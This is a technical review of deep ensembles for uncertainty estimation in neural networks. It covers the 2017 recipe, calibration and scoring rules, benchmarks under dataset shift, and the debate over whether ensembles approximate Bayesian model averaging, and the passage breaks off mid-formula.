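# How the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell held up under dataset shift and Bayesian critique

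## What are deep ensembles, and what did the 2017 paper claim?

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same architecture and training data. Each network, or member, starts from different random weights and trains independently. To make a prediction, the user runs an input through every member and averages their output probabilities. This is meant to better estimate how uncertain the prediction is, because when the members disagree, the average spreads probability over several answers.

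Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell, all then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They posted the paper in December 2016, but it is usually dated 2017, when they published it at the NIPS conference. Ensembles of networks were much older, and entrants in machine-learning contests had long used them to gain accuracy. The new step was to ask whether ensembles also give trustworthy probabilities.

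### Why a network's confidence can mislead

A classification network ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these numbers is usually taken as the network's confidence in its answer. The softmax doesn't guarantee that this confidence matches the fraction of answers that are right. A network is calibrated when the two match. If a calibrated network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

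Many networks of that period were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network, against 4.9 points for a much older five-layer design. They traced the problem to the training loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same images rose, so the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

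Those figures are dated, and later findings are mixed. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image architectures, including vision transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. But *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still describes deep networks as often overconfident, and Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues write in *JUCAL* (2026) that softmax outputs tend to stay overconfident far from the training data.

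Distance from the training data matters because of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates two cases. In the first, the input has changed but still belongs to a known class, like a blurred photograph of a cat. In the second, the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a source or class absent from the training data, like a letter shown to a network trained only on digits. None of the network's possible answers is right for the letter, so the best it can do is give them all low confidence.

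### How to score a probability

Most of the evidence on deep ensembles is reported as three scores, and lower is better for all of them. The NLL is also used as a test score. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the true answer gives a score of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the true class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. Some authors sum the squared errors over the classes, while others, including Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, also divide by the number of classes, so on a thousand-class problem their scores differ by a factor of a thousand.

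Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each class 10% on every input has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling the classes apart. A low ECE therefore means little unless one also knows the accuracy.

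### The Bayesian alternatives

In 2016 the leading approach to uncertainty was Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a prior belief about which weights are plausible and updates it on the training data. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weight settings rather than a single setting. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) then averages the predictions from all the settings in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a network with millions of weights.

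Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian around one solution, and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced a well-known method of this kind in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Their method gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. Each training step draws random noise, scales it by the standard deviation and adds the mean to get a concrete network, then updates both the mean and the standard deviation with ordinary gradients. The loss rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior. Blundell and colleagues described the result as an infinite ensemble for about double the parameters, because one can draw any number of networks from the learned distribution.

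Blundell worked on both approaches, as first author of the 2015 variational paper and third of three authors on the deep ensembles paper. Ovadia and colleagues later cited the 2015 paper as a source for the variational method they compared with ensembles.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, passes the same input through the network many times, and averages the results. It needs only one trained network, and it was the main method compared with deep ensembles in the 2017 experiments.

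### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected to Bayesian neural networks on practical grounds. They argued that these networks are harder to implement and slower to train than ordinary ones, and that the quality of their uncertainty estimates depends on the approximation and on a prior that people often choose for convenience. They proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative that needs few changes to ordinary training.

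First, the training loss should be a proper scoring rule. Classification needs no change, because the standard loss is already the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For regression, where the target is a number, networks usually output one value and minimise squared error, which gives no estimate of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell instead had the network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimised the NLL of a Gaussian, ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), up to a constant. Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the first term penalises large variances on every input.

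The next step is to train M such networks, with M = 5 as the recommended default. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the full training set, with the examples in its own random order. The networks can be trained in parallel on separate machines.

The ensemble averages its members' predictions with equal weight, p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y|x). In regression, the combined variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, so noise in the data and disagreement between members both increase the predicted uncertainty.

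Adversarial training is optional. For each training input, it computes the small change, up to 1% of the input's range, that would raise the loss fastest, and trains on the altered copy with the same label. This is meant to keep predictions smooth around the training points.

Training every member on the full training set broke with common practice. The textbook way to make ensemble members differ is the bootstrap, which gives each member its own sample of N examples, drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of N. The chance that a sample misses a given example is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct data points. Unlike decision trees, neural networks do not need the bootstrap to differ, because training from different random starts already leads to different solutions. Losing data also hurts their performance, and in the paper's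 experiments the bootstrap made results worse.

Later evidence mostly agrees about accuracy. In the simulations of *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), ordinary bootstrap ensembles had larger errors than deep ensembles on all eight datasets. The evidence on uncertainty estimates is less settled. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) reports benefits from bootstrapping and from prior functions, which are fixed random networks added to each member. Heiss and colleagues point out that some statisticians recommend bootstrap samples because they increase disagreement between members, while training on the full dataset probably reduces it.

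### What averaging guarantees

Suppose three ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.55 to the true class. Their log losses are 0.05, 1.20 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.62. The ensemble averages the three probabilities to get 0.60, and its log loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51. The ensemble beats its average member because log loss rises more steeply at low probabilities, so the 0.30 raises the members' mean loss more than the 0.95 lowers it. Averaging the probabilities first reduces the effect of the 0.30.

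This holds for any numbers because the log loss is convex (its curve bends upwards), and for a convex loss the loss of an average can never exceed the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, give the argument for convex losses in general, including the Brier score. The derivation in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) implies that for the Brier score the gain exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions. If the example has only two classes, the members' mean Brier score is 0.232, the ensemble's is 0.160, and the difference of 0.072 is the variance of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.55.

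The inequality applies to each input separately, so it also holds on shifted and OOD data. A lower NLL than the average member's is therefore not evidence that an ensemble handles such data well. Experiments have to measure the size of the gain, which depends on how much the members disagree.

The guarantee does not ensure that the ensemble beats its best member. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) proves that on any single input the best member does at least as well as the ensemble; in the example, the first member's loss is 0.05 and the ensemble's is 0.51. Over a whole dataset the ensemble can still beat every member, because different members are best on different inputs, but this is not guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either. If three members give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 in a two-class problem, two of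 them are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong.

Averaging does not ensure calibration either. Imagine a two-class problem in which one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, and the class occurs at exactly those rates. A second member gives 0.5 to everything. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their average gives 0.7 where the true rate is 0.9, and 0.3 where it is 0.1, so the ensemble is underconfident. Its log loss is 0.44, worse than the first member's 0.33. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that, for two classes, averaging calibrated members that are not identical always produces an uncalibrated result. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, found the same underconfidence on CIFAR-100. Averaging repairs calibration when the members are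 overconfident, as they usually were in 2017.

### The 2017 experiments

The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the class the model rates most probable is wrong.

| Members (M) | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
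| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few members. In theory, if the members are independent, the Brier score approaches a floor and the remaining distance shrinks as 1/M. A floor of about 0.270 reproduces the whole column. By this formula, five members give 80% of the gain possible with an unlimited number, and ten give 90%, so M = 5 is a sensible default. The authors lacked the computing power to run rival methods on ImageNet, so these results compare ensembles only with a single network.

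The comparison with Bayesian methods rests largely on ten small regression datasets. On these, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell compared five-member ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method, using the figures from those methods' original papers. The ensembles had lower NLL than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten datasets, sometimes by a lot (1.38 against 1.99 on a dataset about energy use) and sometimes by less than the error bars. But their root mean squared error, which measures only the accuracy of the central prediction, was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten. Most of these gaps were also within the error bars, though the ensembles were clearly worse on the protein dataset (4.71 against 4.36).

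The authors attribute this to their loss, which trades some accuracy in the mean for a better variance. Their supplementary results partly support this. Five networks trained on squared error alone had a lower error on the energy data (1.61 instead of 2.09) but a much higher NLL (9.54 instead of 1.38). On a yacht dataset, the squared-error networks were worse on both measures. Ensembling accounts for only part of the low NLL. A single network with a learned variance already had an NLL of 1.61 on the energy data, well below that of Monte Carlo dropout, and adding four more networks lowered it to 1.38.

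To test out-of-distribution inputs, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on NotMNIST, images of letters in the same format. They measured entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. On the letters, entropy rose much faster with the number of ensemble members than with the number of Monte Carlo dropout passes, and dropout still gave some letters almost complete confidence. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. They were also similar for networks trained only on ImageNet's dogs and tested on other things, though that experiment compared only ensembles of different sizes. Adversarial training helped on MNIST, but on the house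 numbers its small benefit faded as members were added, and the researchers concluded that it was not strictly necessary.

From these experiments, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell claimed that deep ensembles produce uncertainty estimates "as good or better than approximate Bayesian NNs" and higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples. They tested the first claim against two rival methods, but not against Blundell's variational method. They tested the second on classes the networks had never seen, but not on blurred or rotated images of familiar classes. Ovadia and colleagues used such images in a much larger comparison two years later.

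## Did deep ensembles stay reliable when the data shifted?

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles lost less accuracy and calibration than rival methods on most kinds of shifted data. In most later benchmarks, ensembles also did better under shift than their individual members. It is less clear that they do better than one larger network. Two studies from 2026 describe settings in which ensembles helped little or failed.

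### The 2019 benchmark

Lakshminarayanan co-wrote the benchmark with eight others, so it was not an independent test of his method, but the team published its code and its models' predictions for others to check. The team compared a single ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten members, and variational inference. It also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone, which takes less computation. Under shift, these last-layer versions did little better than the single network and sometimes worse.

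The remaining method, temperature scaling, corrects a network's probabilities after training. It divides the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax, and the user picks the T that minimises the NLL on held-out validation data. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives them 88% and 12%, but with T = 2 it gives them 73% and 27%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method calibrates networks well on ordinary test data. But the validation data resemble the training data, so the chosen T may not suit shifted data.

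The largest tests used images. Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard image architecture, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the median over the 80 distorted versions. For ECE, it also gives the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of the versions exceeded.

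| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
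| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble (M = 10) | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

These Brier scores are sums over the classes, so they are on a different scale from the 2017 ImageNet results.

Ensembles had the best Brier score on both datasets, and their lead in calibration was widest on the distortions that hurt calibration most. Temperature scaling removed more than half of the single network's median ECE on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it lowered the upper-quartile ECE only from 0.164 to 0.129. As in 2017, the first five members brought most of the benefit, though adding more, up to 50, still helped a little.

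Ensembles also did best on text. The team trained a network to sort messages from ten newsgroups, then tested it on messages from ten other newsgroups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on messages from the other newsgroups, which makes such messages easier to filter out by rejecting uncertain predictions.

### Where ensembles did not win

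On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits, but by far the best Brier score when the team strongly rotated or displaced them. It did not do as well on larger problems. On CIFAR-10, the team had to alter the network to make it work, and its Brier score was still worse than that of ensembles. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and it performed poorly throughout on advertising data.

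The advertising data had 37 million records, and the task was to predict whether a user would click on an ad. To simulate shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. Ensembles had the best Brier score until the share passed 60%, after which dropout did better. In median ECE, ensembles (0.100) were no better than a single network (0.097), and dropout was slightly better than both (0.085). Temperature scaling made the single network's Brier score worse.

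About a quarter of the records in this dataset are clicks, so predicting a 25% chance of a click for every ad would give a Brier score of about 0.375. Under shift, the ensembles' median score was barely better, at 0.366, and their upper quartile was worse, at 0.395. On the most heavily altered data, then, the constant prediction would have beaten every method in the comparison.

Every method got worse on every dataset as the shift grew. In the genomics test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mix of those classes and 60 new ones, for which every answer they could give was wrong. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

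### Would one larger network do as well?

A ten-member ensemble has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Under medium and strong shift, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. The team concluded that size does not explain the ensembles' good calibration. But doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, well short of the ensemble's tenfold increase.

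In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble does better under shift than a single network that performs equally well on ordinary test data. Earlier researchers had found that a network's accuracy on an ordinary test set largely predicts its accuracy on a shifted one. On a graph of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, with a point for each network, the points lie close to a line. A method is "effectively robust" only if its points lie above that line, meaning it does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

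To draw the line, Abe and colleagues used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. They also trained more networks and combined them into ensembles of four. Their shifted data included new photographs of the same classes and artificially corrupted images. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. When the team fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. For NLL and the Brier score the relationship was less linear, but the ensembles again did no better on shifted data than single networks with the same score on ordinary data.

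For example, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single, wider network both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers built by the same procedure as the original, both scored about 0.210.

These results are compatible with the 2019 control, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues widened networks by a fixed amount, without matching their accuracy to the ensemble's, and showed that this much extra width did not make them as robust as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues showed that single networks as accurate as an ensemble are usually as robust too. They acknowledged that such a network is not always easy to train and that ensembling is a dependable way to improve whatever network one already has. The 2019 result is therefore more useful to somebody with a fixed architecture, and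 the 2022 result to somebody free to choose a better one.

The objection is weakest for ECE, the measure on which ensembles had led most clearly. Among single networks, ECE on ordinary data barely predicted ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues instead used a related measure based on squared calibration errors, and found that ensembles were again no better under shift than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary data.

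### What disagreement adds

The usual explanation for the ensembles' success is that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions, which measures their disagreement. Suppose one member gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The ensemble averages their predictions to 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the disagreement.

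Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but they were also individually less certain about them. Among ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost identical. Disagreement therefore adds almost no information for detecting shifted images beyond the members' own uncertainty. However, all the shifted datasets kept the original classes, so this finding does not directly cover the 2017 test, in which networks trained on digits were given letters.

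Disagreement was highest on the images where a larger network would also have helped. In the matched pair above, each image's improvement from ensembling correlated at 0.81 with its improvement from the wider network. On CIFAR-10.1 the correlation was 0.76.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles improve when their members are made to disagree more. They trained 574 ensembles, most with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern, so the extra disagreement did not help large networks under shift either.

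Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks already being confident and correct on most images. On such an image, members can disagree only if at least one of them assigns less probability to the right answer. The training term that encourages disagreement cannot target only the images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, so it worsens predictions on the others. Regression does not have this limit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and they found that large networks could benefit there. For classification, they recommend building ensembles from the strongest available networks, even though these tend to agree with one another.

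### Benchmarks since 2025

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 420 networks across eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue slides with a different stain, whereas most earlier benchmarks had relied on artificial corruptions. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average, whichever calibration method the team added. The team drew members at random from a pool of different architectures, so these were not standard deep ensembles. It also did not compare them with single networks of equal accuracy, which leaves the objection from 2022 unanswered.

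In the same study, Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling of single networks held up much better under shift if the validation set also included a small number of unrelated images, such as the photographs of textures they used. With ensembles, adding these images often made calibration worse. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better. Compared with scaling the finished ensemble, this improved calibration on shifted data but often worsened it on ordinary data. Rahaman and Thiery had proved that averaging calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble. This may explain both effects, because underconfidence is an error on ordinary data but offsets the overconfidence that shift causes.

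*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the 2019 protocol on CIFAR-10. Deep ensembles again beat a single network, dropout and BatchEnsemble, a variant that uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. On the strongest corruptions, though, the deep ensemble was only 57.5% accurate, with an ECE of 0.206. Results on tabular data are more mixed. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), deep ensembles had the best NLL under shift, but a single network was better calibrated on one of the two datasets.

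The problem persists with large pretrained models. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best calibration from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from such models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports less encouraging results for satellite image models under heavy cloud, where temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.40 unchanged and ensembles only partly reduced it. The ensemble members were small separate classifiers on top of a pretrained model, which gives them less room to differ than full networks.

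The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats the 2019 benchmark as the standard evidence that ensembles' performance declines least under dataset shift. It also recommends comparing methods that use the same amount of compute, because much of the ensembles' apparent advantage comes from training several networks.

### Graph networks

Most of this evidence concerns images. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested whether the results carry over to graphs, such as road networks or molecules. They studied graph neural networks, which make predictions by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. Across eight datasets, ensembles of five gave the true answers only slightly more probability than a single network did. The gain was below 1% in classification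 and typically about 5% in regression, with 14% in the best case. On image benchmarks it is usually around 20%, and the 2017 NLL figures for five members on ImageNet correspond to 16%.

The worst result came from a dataset of traffic speeds. A constant forecast using the mean and variance of the training data had an NLL of 1.37. The ensemble of graph networks scored 2.39, only slightly better than a single network's 2.51, because all its members were overconfident in the same way. A Bayesian graph network scored 1.32, slightly better than the constant forecast, so this kind of network was not inevitably overconfident.

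To test dataset shift, Vieira and colleagues trained networks on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested them on nodes with dense ones. Performance fell sharply on both datasets. On one, the share of variation the ensemble explained dropped from 60% to 36%. Yet the gain from ensembling stayed below 3% on that dataset and below 1% on the other. Disagreement between ensemble members did not grow enough to reflect the larger errors.

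The team traces this to the way graph networks smooth their predictions. All members fit the labelled nodes, so their predictions nearly match there. If predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members' predictions cannot differ much on the nodes in between. For networks that fit the labels exactly, the team proves that the total variance between members is at most (ρ − E)/λ. Here ρ limits how much predictions vary between neighbours, E is the least variation that fitting the labels requires, and λ is small when some nodes have only weak links to the labelled ones. The members have different weights even though their predictions are nearly the same. Averaging those weights into a single network generally gave worse results than using one member alone. The bound covers only predictions about nodes and leaves out the training process, so it is a partial explanation.

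### When uncertainty steers data collection

In most benchmarks, researchers choose the shift in advance, but in robotics, using a model's uncertainty to choose where to measure next can cause the shift. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated oil spills. Four robotic boats take measurements, a model reconstructs the whole spill from them, and a planner sends the boats where the model is uncertain. The paper compared five-member deep ensembles against dropout, a Gaussian process (a classical statistical model for maps) and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs its own uncertainty.

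On measurements from random paths, like those in the training data, the ensembles did reasonably well. Their root mean squared error was 0.084, against 0.100 for dropout and 0.036 for the evidential network. But when the models guided the boats with one of the planners, the ensemble's error rose from 0.083 with a small travel budget per boat to 0.122 with three times that budget and 0.135 with six times. More data made its reconstruction worse, even as its average uncertainty fell. The other three models improved with more data.

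The measurements that the ensemble-guided boats collected were good enough for the evidential network, whose error on them was only 0.020. The ensemble also failed on measurements from boats that the evidential network had guided. A large part of its failure, though perhaps not all, came from the high share of measurements taken on the spill. In a typical training example, 22% of the measured points lay on the spill, but boats that followed the neural networks' uncertainty took about half or more of their measurements there. When the team applied the same routes to unrelated spills, where fewer of the points touched oil, the ensemble's excess error over the evidential network fell from 0.116 to 0.064 for the ensemble-guided boats.

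Casado-Pérez and colleagues did not test the ensemble's members separately, but squared error is convex too, so the members' average squared error must have been at least as large as the ensemble's. The members had all learned from the same training spills, and averaging their predictions could not correct an error they shared.

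## Are deep ensembles a form of Bayesian model averaging?

Deep ensembles approximate Bayesian model averaging (BMA) only loosely, though about as closely as some established Bayesian methods do. Their similarity to BMA cannot fully explain their reliability under dataset shift, because in 2021 a much closer approximation to BMA handled corrupted images worse than an ensemble did.

### Averaging or combining

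Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian for a theoretical reason as well as practical ones. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) assumes that exactly one of the available hypotheses is true, and it spreads weight over several only because limited data leave it uncertain which one. An ensemble combines hypotheses into a model that can be better than any one of them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore expected ensembles to do better than BMA when none of the hypotheses is true. They also warned that even exact BMA might not be robust to dataset shift.

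The distinction comes from a two-page note by Minka (2002), *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, which many authors date to 2000. In Minka's example, each of three overlapping circles is a hypothesis about where the points of a class lie. A point actually belongs to the class if it is inside at least two circles, so an equal vote among the circles is always right. But as data arrive, BMA shifts its weight to whichever circle fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls.

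The shift can be fast. If the model sets each circle's error rate at 20%, each mistake divides a circle's weight by four (0.8/0.2) relative to a circle that got the point right, so ten extra mistakes leave it with about a millionth of the other's weight. Minka's remedy is to apply BMA to weighted combinations of the circles, which again gives the equal vote.

### The Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that deep ensembles belong on the Bayesian side. Their starting point is the prediction that BMA gives for an input x:

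p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Here D is the training data, w is a setting of the network's weights, and p(w|D) is the posterior. Ordinary training replaces the integral with a single point, the weights at which training stops.

In a later post, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Wilson and Izmailov (2021) note that computing budgets usually allow averaging over only 10 to 100 settings of a network's weights, so the choice of settings matters. Useful settings have high posterior probability and give different predictions. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable basins, and networks in one give the true class a probability of 0.9 while networks in the other give it 0.3. The correct average is 0.6. One network from each basin gives that average, whereas a hundred from the first basin give 0.9. Variational inference usually samples around a single solution, while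 training from several random starts tends to reach several basins.

A deep ensemble can thus be read as a posterior made of M equal point masses, one at each member's weights. The integral then becomes (1/M) Σ p(y|x, wₘ), which is the ensemble's averaging formula.

Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's distinction but deny that it counts against deep ensembles. All members share one architecture, and training pushes each towards the most probable weights. As the amount of data grows, the posterior concentrates on one solution, and they expect the members to converge on it, collapsing the ensemble to a single model just as BMA does. They point out that Monte Carlo dropout, which many people call Bayesian, never collapses like this. But their argument concerns very large amounts of data. With realistic amounts, how closely a deep ensemble approximates BMA depends on how well a few trained networks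 represent the posterior.

### Do separate runs give different predictions?

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured functional diversity, the degree to which networks that fit the training data equally well give different predictions on new inputs. They compared networks from independent training runs with networks drawn from a single run. The single-run networks were either snapshots from different stages of training or samples around the final weights, produced with dropout, with Gaussians fitted to recent weights, or by stepping in random directions.

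Samples around one solution could lie far from it in weight space and still make similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, independent training runs combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the sampling methods, which gained disagreement mainly by losing accuracy.

The difference grew under dataset shift. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on images of house numbers, and measured how far five networks' predictions lay from their average using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 for a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent, a common choice in variational inference.

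This supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that samples drawn around one solution with little compute are redundant. It does not show that the ensemble's average is close to the BMA prediction, because that would require a reference estimate of the BMA prediction for comparison.

### A small problem with a known answer

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can supply such a reference. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which low ground means high posterior probability. In each round, HMC gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If it runs long enough, the accepted points are samples from the true posterior.

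Wilson and Izmailov used HMC on a regression problem with one input, and compared the result with an ensemble of 50 networks and with variational inference. The ensemble was closer to the HMC result, and like HMC it became uncertain in the gaps between clusters of data, where variational inference stayed very confident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the HMC result, while drawing more samples made almost no difference for variational inference.

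D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, also fitted a curve to separate clusters of data, but found that an ordinary ensemble missed the uncertainty that HMC showed between the clusters. Success on one such toy problem is therefore weak evidence about ensembles in general.

### Weights, convergence and guarantees

One objection is that BMA would not weight the ensemble members equally. Wilson and Izmailov reply that training runs end at very similar losses, with a similarly shaped posterior around each solution, so the correct weights should be nearly equal. But the posterior depends on the total loss over the training set, which magnifies small differences in average loss. If two networks differ by 0.001 in average loss over 50,000 images, their total losses differ by 50, and one network's likelihood is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the other's. The width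 of the posterior around each network also affects its weight, and could offset this difference or add to it. Wilson and Izmailov also argue, correctly, that numerical integration does not require the weights that random sampling would suggest, but this does not show that equal weights are right.

Another objection is that an ensemble need not approach the BMA prediction, however many members it has, because training moves each member to a peak of the posterior without accounting for how much probability surrounds that peak. Wilson and Izmailov concede this, but point out that a Gaussian around one solution does not converge to the posterior either, and researchers still call that Bayesian. To the objection that ensembles lack approximation guarantees, they reply that practical rivals lack them too and that a method without guarantees may still work well.

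These replies show that researchers apply the label inconsistently, but not that ensembles approximate BMA well. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still lists the lack of a formal justification as a limitation, though it credits Wild and colleagues (2023) with a more rigorous link to variational inference. It also describes a variant by Pearce and colleagues (2020) that makes the ensemble approximate the posterior by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior.

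Some critics add that deep ensembles have no prior. Wilson and Izmailov answer that the usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. This is true for networks trained with that penalty, but the 2017 recipe does not require it. For regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mentioned a prior only as an extension worth trying.

### Making the members repel each other

D'Angelo and Fortuin changed the training procedure so that the ensemble does converge to the posterior. At each step, member i moves according to

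wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [∇ log p(wᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

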